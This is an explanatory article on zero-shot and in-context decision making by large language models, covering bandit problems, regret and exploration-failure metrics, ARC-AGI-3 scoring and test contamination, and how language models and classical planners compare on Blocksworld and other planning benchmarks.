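# Zero-shot and in-context decision making by large language models

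## Deciding from a prompt while the weights stay fixed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this to build a sentence. If the sentence names an action, such as pressing a blue button, opening a fridge or showing an advertisement, other software can carry it out, and the model is then making decisions. Often nobody has trained the model on the problem, so it has to rely on the text it is given. In zero-shot decision making, that text is only a written description of the problem, while in-context decision making adds a growing record of the model's earlier actions and their results.

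A model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the network that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The context is all the text the model receives as input for its next output, including instructions, history and its own notes. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) at a time, and current models can process far more.

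Because the weights do not change in use, nothing carries over from one call to the next. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues treat the model as a function without memory that maps a prompt to an answer. An earlier result can affect a later answer only if it is put back into the prompt. Usually the software around the model, called a harness, does this. The harness controls what the model sees, what information is kept between steps and which tools the model has. The textbook defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

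### States, actions, rewards and the bandit

The standard way to describe a decision problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. An agent starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and arrives in a new state, where it acts again. Suppose the task is to fetch milk from a closed fridge in a simulated kitchen. Opening the fridge earns no reward itself, but it changes the state so that the agent can grab the milk.

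The agent's policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which it picks an action given what it has seen. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the whole run, even if some steps earn nothing. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this in the usual way, as a Markov decision process. The process includes a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, so that a reward arriving k steps later than another counts γ^k times as much.

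A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a decision problem without changing states. It has several options, called arms, each with an unknown reward distribution, and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Choosing an arm does not affect later rewards from any arm. In the Bernoulli bandit, the simplest version, arm a gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability μ_a and 0 otherwise. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that bandit algorithms stay simple because bandits depend on immediate feedback rather than long chains of state changes.

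Agents can still fail at bandit problems because they must balance exploitation, which means choosing the action that looks best on the evidence so far, with exploration, which means choosing an action to learn its value even if another looks better now. An agent that only exploits can settle on a mediocre arm after a lucky start and never find the better one, while an agent that only explores will find the best arm but fail to make use of it. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested language models on bandits in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* because bandits isolate this conflict, and they regard handling it as a prerequisite for harder problems. But bandits involve no planning, so a model could do well on them and still fail at problems that require it.

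### The same weights, a different choice

Let q stand for the task description and C_t for the record after t actions, so that C_0 is empty. The policy of a fixed model is then

π(a | q, C_t),

the probability that it picks action a, given the description and the record so far. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write π with a subscript θ for the weights, and the point of the notation is that θ is the same at every t. The harness writes q and C_t into the prompt, the model answers with an action, the environment returns a reward, and the harness appends the action and its reward to the record, which gives C_{t+1}. Then the loop starts again. An entry in the record can be a single button press or, as in some of Kwon and colleagues' experiments, a whole computer program together with the share of tests it passed.

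Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the same results to update the model's weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) compares this gradient-based adaptation with in-context adaptation. Gradient-based adaptation replaces the weights θ with θ' = θ − α∇L, where L is a loss computed from the agent's experience, ∇L is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. In-context adaptation leaves θ unchanged, so only the input text differs at the next decision.

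A five-button bandit makes this concrete. The prompt below follows the pattern of one that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, in simpler words. Before the first press, the model receives this:

> You have five buttons in front of you: blue, green, red, yellow and purple. Each press gives either 1 point or nothing. Each button has its own fixed, unknown chance of giving a point. You have 20 presses and should try to score as many points as possible. Answer with one colour only.
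>
> Record: no presses yet.
>
> Which button do you press next?

After six presses the harness sends the whole text again. The description is the same to the letter, and only the record differs:

> Record: blue 1, green 0, red 1, red 0, blue 1, yellow 0.

The answer is a colour, so the policy here is five probabilities, one for each button. A setting called temperature determines how these probabilities become a press. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely continuation, and at temperature 1 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran both, using temperature 0 to see what the model does without random sampling.

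Nothing in the description favours any button. If a model still strongly favours blue on the first press, the preference comes from associations with the words or their order that training left in the weights. This is the model's prior, its expectations about the options before any results are available.

Before the seventh press, blue has paid twice in two presses, red once in two, and green and yellow not at all in one press each. Purple is untried. Someone who initially considered every chance of paying between 0 and 1 equally likely would now estimate blue's chance at 3/4, red's and purple's at 1/2, and green's and yellow's at 1/3. Exploitation therefore means pressing blue, but on the same assumptions there is a one in four chance that purple is the better button. Trying purple may well increase the expected total payout with 14 presses left, but not with only one left, because no later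 press could use the result.

A language model need not do this arithmetic, and it may do something much cruder. But Run and Ding think that to adapt successfully, it must do some computation with the same effect, so that evidence in the context shifts the balance between competing guesses about the hidden task.

### Acting, adapting, and training to adapt

People often confuse three claims about a model: that it can act on a description, that it can adapt to the results of its actions, and that it was trained to adapt. Evidence for one can be very weak evidence for another.

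Acting zero-shot, written π(a | q, C_0) in the notation above, means acting on a description of the task, with no worked examples of that task and no feedback yet. Brown and colleagues noted that earlier writers had used "zero-shot" for any method that leaves the weights unchanged, even when the prompt held demonstrations, and they restricted the term to prompts with only an instruction. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had models write plans for household tasks, and each prompt held one worked example from a different task. This fits the definition above, though only just, because the example mostly shows what a plan should look like. To rule out feedback, they counted only one plan per task, because repeated tries would amount to probing the environment for information the model was not supposed to have.

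In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by examples or experience in its context, with the weights unchanged. When the experience consists of the model's own actions and the rewards they earned, it is called in-context reinforcement learning. A long prompt does not show that either is happening. Run and Ding propose testing for learning by keeping the current situation the same, replacing the record in the context with a different valid one, and checking whether the model's choice shifts in the direction the new record implies. In the button example, this could mean swapping "blue" and "green" throughout the record. A model that keeps pressing blue has not learned from the record, regardless of its score. A changed choice counts as learning only if it is also better for the task the new record describes.

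Moeini and colleagues look at a different sign, which they call in-context improvement, where performance rises as relevant material accumulates in the context. This is easier to measure but also easier to misread. If the score rises, something in the context is helping, but the model might be imitating its earlier attempts and making little use of their rewards. Kwon and colleagues argue that models mostly do this when the prompt contains only raw attempts and their scores.

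Training to adapt concerns how the weights came about. An engineer can train a network on thousands of bandits until it handles new ones well, and then freeze it. The formula π(a | q, C_t) describes that network just as well as it describes a general-purpose chat model that somebody has handed a bandit for the first time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make the point that success with the specially trained kind does not settle whether general-purpose models explore. (Methods for this sort of training have a literature of their own.)

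### Where the idea comes from

Before large language models, researchers trained networks specifically to adapt to new tasks without changing their weights. In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, on a series of related prediction tasks. After enough training, it could improve on new tasks with its weights held constant. It received the correct answer after every step. In 2016 two groups replaced the correct answer with a reward.

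In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 20,000 episodes. In one experiment, each episode was a new two-armed bandit with 100 pulls, and each arm's probability of reward was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At each step the network received its last action, the resulting reward and the trial number. The researchers then fixed the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but worse than the Gittins index, a method with a proof of optimality. Without the reward input, it performed no better than chance. The network was therefore using its rewards, and it adapted through changes in its internal activity.

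Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used the same arrangement in *RL²* and described it as slow learning in the weights and fast learning in the activations. With five arms and 100 rounds, their network earned 78.7 points on average, against 49.9 for random choices and 78.3 for an approximation of the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 rounds, it earned 438.9, less than the Gittins approximation's 463.7. In both studies the test bandits were of the kind the network had trained on, or close relatives, so the results do not show a general ability to cope with unfamiliar problems.

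GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, with no bandits or rewards. Brown and colleagues found that its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several, without a weight update. They left open whether the model learns a new task from such examples or recognises one it met during training. For trivia, recognition is a plausible explanation, because examples of other questions do not contain the answer. In a new bandit problem, however, the experimenter draws the payouts after training is over. The weights may hold a good strategy for bandits in general, but the model can find out which button pays out only from the record of earlier choices and payouts.

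Researchers soon moved from having models answer questions to having them plan actions. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for writing code, household tasks such as making breakfast in a simulator called VirtualHome. The plans read well, but only 18% were executable as written. The researchers then matched each step to the closest action the simulator permits, fed the corrected step back into the prompt, and chose a prompt example similar to the task. This raised the share of executable plans to 79% without changing the models' weights, though human judges rated the plans somewhat less correct.

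Moeini and colleagues credit Laskin and colleagues with coining the term "in-context reinforcement learning", for a network trained on the histories of other learning algorithms. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked whether ordinary chat models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) could solve a bandit problem from a prompt, without such training. Those models are now several generations old, and running a fixed model inside a harness is now a standard way to build an agent.

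Assessing how well such an agent decides raises three questions. The first is how the model uses a description, both before and after results begin to come in. The second is how to measure a series of choices when the reward depends partly on luck. The usual measure is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best action from the start. The third is whether the model would choose the same way if the buttons had other names or the same odds were worded differently.

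## How performance on sequential tasks is scored

An agent can press the best of five buttons three times in a row and get nothing, so the points it collects are a poor measure of how well it chose. Bandit researchers therefore score the choices themselves. The experimenter knows each button's true chance of giving points, and can calculate how many points a series of presses would earn on average and how many more the best button would have earned.

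### Regret

Call the highest mean reward of any arm μ*, and let Δ_a = μ* − μ_a be the gap between the best arm and arm a. The gap is what one press of arm a loses on average. Regret, as Agrawal and Goyal (2011) define it in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, adds up these losses over T rounds:

R_T = T·μ* − E[μ_{a_1} + … + μ_{a_T}] = Σ_a Δ_a · E[n_a],

where a_t is the arm chosen in round t, n_a is the number of times the agent chose arm a, and E stands for the average over all the ways luck could have gone.

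In the main test that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, one button pays with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. Over 100 rounds, always pressing the best button would earn 60 points on average, and every press of another button costs 0.2. The regret of a few simple agents follows by counting their wrong presses:

| Behaviour over 100 rounds | Wrong presses | Expected regret |
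|---|---|---|
| Tries each button once, then stays with the best | 4 | 0.8 |
| Tries each button once, then stays with a bad one | 99 | 19.8 |
| Picks a button at random every time | 80 on average | 16 |
| Stays with the best in half its runs and with a bad one in the other half | 51.5 on average | 10.3 |

Judged by regret alone, the last agent is clearly better than random choice. A longer test would not change that, because the agent loses 0.1 points per round on average and random choice loses 0.16. But in half of its runs, the agent will never recover, because it no longer presses the best button and so gets no new evidence that this button is the best.

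### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

A regret of 10.3 is hard to interpret without a baseline. To provide baselines, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran three standard algorithms on the same bandit, 1,000 times each.

The greedy algorithm presses each of the five buttons once, then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far, with no further exploration. If the best button gives no reward on its first press and any other button does, greedy never chooses the best button again, because its average is zero and the other button's average stays above zero. With these reward probabilities, the chance of that is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%. In other runs, greedy stops choosing the best button after bad luck in later rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that in 48% of runs, greedy did not choose the best button even once in the second half of 100 rounds. Pressing each button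 more times at the start makes this failure less common but doesn't eliminate it.

The greedy algorithm gets stuck because it receives feedback only on the arm it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts this with an investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning and sees in the evening how every stock moved, and so keeps learning about the stocks they did not buy.

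UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each arm by adding a bonus of √(C/n_a) to its average reward, where n_a is the number of times the arm has been pressed, and picks the arm with the highest score. These experiments use C = 1, so the bonus is 1 after one press, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. As a result, UCB soon retries an arm that has done badly twice but takes much longer to retry one that has done badly fifty times.

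Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible payout rates, based on the results so far. In every round, it draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Its chance of picking an arm therefore equals the probability that the arm is the best, given those results.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three arms. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. A greedy algorithm picks the first and will probably never return to the third. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It still tries the third arm, about which little is known, but not the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first. A cruder method, ε-greedy, acts greedily most of the time and otherwise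 picks an arm at random, so it would explore the second arm as often as the third, even though the third is much more likely to be the best.

For a fixed gap, the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while greedy's average regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds because some fraction of its runs stays stuck on a worse arm. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, ran the same five-arm bandit for 500 rounds. UCB had a regret of 17.6, Thompson sampling 25.7 and greedy 48.5. Greedy missed the best arm for the whole second half in 46.5% of its runs. A stuck run loses 99.8 points over 500 rounds, so these runs account for nearly all of greedy's regret.

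Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model run at temperature 0, had a regret of 90.0, worse than the 80 expected from random choice. In 90% of its 20 runs, it never chose the best arm during the second half, and overall it chose the best arm 10% of the time. These results are consistent with the model choosing the same arm throughout each run, and that arm happening to be the best one in two of the 20 runs.

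On shorter tests the ranking can reverse. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) compares greedy with UCB for different numbers of arms and rounds, and greedy has lower average regret over a range of problems between the easy and the very long ones. An agent with low regret on a short test may therefore not be exploring at all.

### Catching failures that the average hides

Tests of language models are usually short. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mostly used 100 rounds and 10 or 20 runs per set-up. Luck alone shifts a single run's total by about 5 points in either direction, and the average over ten runs varies even more when some runs are stuck and others are not. The team found that rewards at this scale could not separate good methods from bad ones. When they doubled the rounds to 200, the median reward was 0.60 for greedy and 0.59 for Thompson sampling, on a scale where 0 is the expected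 reward of a bad arm and 1 that of the best. Yet 47% of the greedy runs had abandoned the best arm, compared with practically none of the Thompson runs. Over 100 rounds, one GPT-4 set-up had a higher median reward than UCB even though half its runs were stuck.

So they counted the failures directly, with three statistics.

**SuffFailFreq(t)** is the share of runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm from round t to the end. Such a run is called a suffix failure. The usual choice for t is the halfway point, T/2. The half-stuck agent in the table above would score 50%.

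**MinFrac(t)** detects the opposite fault, an agent that keeps spreading its choices evenly. It is the share of the first t rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, averaged over runs. With K arms it can be at most 1/K, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues multiply it by K to get a number between 0 and 1. An agent that presses five buttons in strict rotation scores 1. In a good run the value falls over time as the agent stops choosing the bad arms.

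**GreedyFrac** is the share of rounds in which the agent picks an arm with the highest average reward so far, as a greedy algorithm would.

Over 100 rounds of the five-arm bandit, the three algorithms scored as follows:

| | SuffFailFreq(T/2) | K × MinFrac(T) | GreedyFrac | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| UCB | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

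The first two statistics have to be read together, because an agent that picks at random will almost never have a suffix failure. Its chance of missing the best of five buttons for 50 rounds is 0.8⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 70,000. GreedyFrac has no ideal value and is mainly used to explain a result. A suffix failure is a prediction that the agent will keep missing the best button, but an agent that ignored it for 50 rounds could in principle return to it in round 101. To check, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran one GPT-4 set-up for 500 rounds, and the stuck runs pulled the reward well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

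These measures don't help if the bandit is too easy. Suppose two arms give a reward with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and a greedy agent starts by trying each once. In 64% of runs, the good arm gives a reward and the bad arm doesn't. The reverse happens in only 4% of runs, and the agent then gets stuck on the bad arm right away. An agent that never explores may therefore look fine over a handful of runs. GPT-4 did well in an early test with two arms and a gap of this size, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that the test was too simple to be evidence of exploration.

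### What a test costs, and why single rounds mislead

Each round of a run is a separate call to the model, so testing one set-up on one bandit takes N × T calls for N runs of T rounds. Results also depend on the prompt's wording, so researchers have to repeat the test with many prompts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues combined five yes-or-no choices about the prompt into 32 designs. Testing some of these at a second temperature brought the total to 48 set-ups for GPT-3.5. At 20 runs of 100 rounds each, that is 96,000 calls for one bandit, and they made about 200,000 calls in total. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much per call, so they tested it on only ten representative set-ups with ten runs each. Ten runs estimate the failure rate only roughly. If five of them fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

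Scoring only a model's next choice after a ready-made record avoids long runs, but it can miss failures that those runs reveal. One study tested this method with GPT-3.5, using 30-round records generated by random choice, UCB and Thompson sampling. The model and the standard algorithms were each given 50 records of each kind. Normal behaviour depended heavily on how the record was generated. UCB picked one of the least-tried arms 46% of the time after a random record, but only 9% of the time after a record generated by UCB itself. Two GPT-3.5 set-ups that failed over full runs looked normal by this test.

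Pressing the blue button because it has given the best rewards so far is reasonable in almost any single round, but an agent that does so every round is stuck. The agent's past choices also determine what evidence it has, so a history generated by the UCB algorithm may put it in a situation it would never have reached by itself.

### Plans that a validator accepts

Computing regret requires known payouts, and many tasks have a goal instead. In a planning problem, the model reads a description of the starting situation, the possible actions and the goal, then writes out a whole sequence of actions. A validator, an ordinary program with an exact list of what each action requires and changes, then checks this plan. It goes through the plan from the starting situation, rejects it at the first action whose requirements are not met, and checks at the end whether the goal has been reached. For example,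 it rejects a plan at the step of grabbing the milk if that step comes before opening the fridge. The score is the share of problems for which the model's plan passes.

A plan validator is deterministic and accepts any plan that works, including one the experimenter didn't anticipate. But it gives a thirty-step plan with one misplaced step the same score as a plan in which all thirty steps are wrong, and it doesn't penalize unnecessary steps. Validation is stricter than the executability measure that Huang and colleagues used in VirtualHome, because the plan must also reach the goal.

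Some evaluators check whether repeated runs agree, which is a poor substitute for counting successes. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 12 tasks that an agent had failed partway through. They had three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family try to recover by retrying, checking the current result, or bringing in a replacement agent, and measured how often independent runs agreed on which option worked best. With one attempt per option, runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed 85.4% of the time, but the winning option succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. The runs agreed only when all three options had failed and tied at zero.

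They also prove that the problem extends beyond ties. Two options that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same pattern of winners as two options at 0.2 and 0.1, because swapping successes with failures turns one case into the other. Regret doesn't distinguish these cases either, since always taking the worse option adds 0.1 to regret per round in both. An agent with zero regret still fails 80% of the time if its best option succeeds only 20% of the time, so reports of regret should also include the plain success rate.

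Evaluators also have to decide how to handle unusable answers. In 487 of the 864 attempts that Xu and colleagues recorded, the model failed to follow the required protocol. Gurjar and colleagues count an unreadable answer in a bandit as no reward and a loss of 0.2, the same as pressing a bad button. That is defensible, since an agent that cannot name a button is of little use, but it mixes formatting errors into a score meant to measure exploration.

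### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games that the foundation built to test how AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. Each game has several levels. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an AI system needs on each level with the number a person needed.

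Let h be the human number of actions for level l and a the AI system's number. ARC Prize writes the level's score as

S_l = min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that matches the human scores 1. One that needs twice as many actions scores (1/2)² = 0.25, whereas the unsquared ratio would give 0.5. ARC Prize chose the square to separate systems that are nearly as efficient as people from systems that succeed by trying everything. Taken literally, the formula allows a score of 1.15², about 1.32, for a level completed in very few actions, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum score for a level.

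Later levels are harder and count for more. Level l has weight l, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. If the system completes the first k of n levels, its score for the game is

E = min( (1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + n·S_n)/(1 + … + n) ),

with S_l = 0 for levels it did not finish. The first term is a ceiling. A system that finishes four of five levels can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it was. At twice the human number of actions on those four levels, it would get 16.7%. The final result is the average over all games.

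Exploring uses up actions here, just as it adds to regret in a bandit. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. ARC Prize reports the monetary cost separately and limits it by stopping a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A level finished just before the cut-off earns 4%.

To set the human baseline for each level, ARC Prize had about ten members of the public play each game for the first time, ranked only those who completed the level by their number of actions, and used the middle count (the higher of the two if the middle falls between two people). According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 14 people tried the game bp35 and two finished it. So a score of 100% means matching a typical successful player, and many people would score well below that.

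ARC Prize made the human baseline less strict on April 14, 2026, by replacing the second-best player with the median player, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It also raised the cap on a level's score from 1.0 to 1.15. In at least one level, an unlucky early move could put the old baseline out of reach no matter how well the player did afterwards. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so older results remain roughly comparable.

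### Whether the problem is new to the model

A test of how a model handles unfamiliar problems is valid only if the model has not seen those problems in training. Bandit problems largely meet this condition because the experimenter draws the payouts after training. But the five-arm bandit with payouts of 0.6 and 0.4 now appears in several papers. A model trained on those papers that recognised the set-up could infer the gap between the payouts, though not which arm pays more. Varying the payouts and the number of arms between tests prevents this.

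The problem is more serious for puzzles. The two earlier ARC-AGI tests present puzzles as grids of numbers from 0 to 9, and each number has a fixed colour when people view the grids on a screen. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta while working on such a puzzle. The prompt presented the puzzle in numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, so the model must have learned the colour code in training.

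This does not show that Gemini 3 had seen the particular puzzle, since ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles private. ARC Prize suspects instead that the model was trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of them, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. The private puzzles are then new only in their details, so solving them takes much less adaptation than the test is meant to require. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened by accident or on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores.

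Keeping the test problems secret is not enough if they closely resemble the public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published 25 games, kept 110 private, and deliberately gave the private games different mechanics. It also checked whether the games differed enough from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This is a sensible check on variety, but it doesn't show what was in a model's training data.

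Results on the public games are weak evidence of how well a system handles unfamiliar games. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two systems that scored 100% and 99.9% on these games in July 2026. Their builders could study the games beforehand, though the systems may well be excellent players. For its official results, ARC Prize uses hidden games, gives every model the same short prompt and adds no harness made for the test.

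A slip like the colour code is good evidence that a model learned about that kind of problem in training. But a model can use what it learned without mentioning it in its output, so the absence of such a slip proves very little.

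## Acting on a written description alone

A model that receives a written description has to find a plan, not just check one as a validator does. For example, in Blocksworld, a standard test problem in planning research, a robot hand moves blocks on a table one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The rules allow four actions. Each has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

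| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

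The model first has to work out from these rules what each action requires and changes. It also has to keep track of the state. Once the hand has lifted C, for instance, A is clear, but the hand can't pick up anything else.

Then the model has to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. At the start only two actions are possible, picking up B and unstacking C. Picking up B and stacking it on C achieves half of the goal at once, but it buries A under two blocks. Moving C to the table and stacking A on B achieves the other half, but now B is under A and can't go onto C. Either way, the hand has to undo some of its work. This plan avoids both traps:

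1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The model still has to write the plan in the required format.

Three blocks can form 13 arrangements on the table, so trying every possibility is easy. Five blocks can form 501, and ten almost 59 million, so larger tasks need a strategy.

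Now take the same task with random strings for names. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, used strings of 16 characters, shortened here to the first four:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| u64y x | tv30 x, af9t x, cql4 | a46z x | tv30 x, af9t x, cql4 |
| kip9 x | a46z x | tv30 x, af9t x, cql4 | a46z x |
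| j4gv x y | a46z x, tv30 y | b6e9 x y, tv30 x, cql4 | a46z x, tv30 y |
| wio5 x y | b6e9 x y, tv30 x, cql4 | a46z x, tv30 y | b6e9 x y, tv30 x, cql4 |

The starting facts are b6e9 C A, af9t A, af9t B, tv30 B, tv30 C and cql4. The goal is b6e9 A B and b6e9 B C. The solution is wio5 C A, kip9 C, u64y B, j4gv B C, u64y A, j4gv A B, which is the earlier plan translated word for word into the new vocabulary. Someone who didn't know these were blocks could still find it by matching strings and working backward from the goal, since only j4gv makes a b6e9 fact true, j4gv needs an a46z fact, and so on back to the start.

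Classical planners, which are programs that search through states by applying the rules, do equally well on both versions. A language model may not, because ordinary names carry information beyond the rules. In most text, people who pick something up are then holding it. A model can use such associations to guess a sensible next step without working through the rules, and random strings take that help away. (How a network comes to represent renamed actions internally is a separate question.)

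### From plausible plans to checked ones

The early work on zero-shot planning gave models no rules. In Huang and colleagues' 2022 household experiments, the model had to produce steps without being told what the simulator allowed. The simulator supported 42 basic actions, so a step such as "microwave the chocolate milk" could fail because it had no matching action or object.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that tests of this kind mostly measure whether a model knows which actions might be relevant, rather than whether it can order them so that they don't interfere with each other, a skill many everyday tasks hardly require. They also point out that human judges tend to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt.

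Their group had already built a stricter test, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which puts the complete rules into the prompt and uses a validator to check the plans. It contains eight kinds of test, including writing a plan, finding an optimal plan, predicting what a plan will do and replanning after an unexpected change. It also includes versions of its tasks with the terms renamed. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and one block "craves" another instead of being on top of it. Drew McDermott introduced this kind of renaming at the 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs worked for any domain.

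In the 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld tasks zero-shot. It solved one task when the descriptions used the misleading words and none when they used random strings. Of 50 people who each tried one ordinary task after seeing an example, 39 succeeded. Even when the researchers ignored all preconditions and let no action make a fact false, about 39% of GPT-4's plans for the ordinary tasks missed the goal. They concluded that any planning success the models had probably came from matching patterns.

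Later results partly supported this. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) tested a model trained to plan under ordinary names. It scored 0% on renamed Blocksworld and tended to write the original action names, which were not in the prompt. Unfamiliar words were only part of the problem, however. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave GPT-4 a full dictionary for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into block terms, its success rate rose only to 10%.

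Reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, brought the first large improvement. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary tasks, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. The best older model they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary tasks and under 1% with misleading words. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps, even with ordinary names.

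### Reasoning models against classical planners

A much harder test shows how much models have improved since then. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some of the plans exceed 1,000 steps.

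Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had both won tracks of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

The prompt contained the rules and the task in a formal planning notation, a checklist of common mistakes, and two worked examples from other domains. The test is not strictly zero-shot because of these examples, but neither came from the eight test domains, so the models still had to apply rules without a sample plan for them. One example domain, Logistics, resembles the Transport tasks, since both involve delivering packages.

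Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in a later revision, solved 245 tasks. They then replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings and ran the models again:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
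| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The earlier conclusion that language models cannot plan no longer holds for tasks of this kind. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of the best planner. Some valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for an elevator task. A single illegal action would have invalidated a plan, so a model cannot write valid plans this long by producing steps that merely sound right.

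The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rebuild stacks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: robots paint a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
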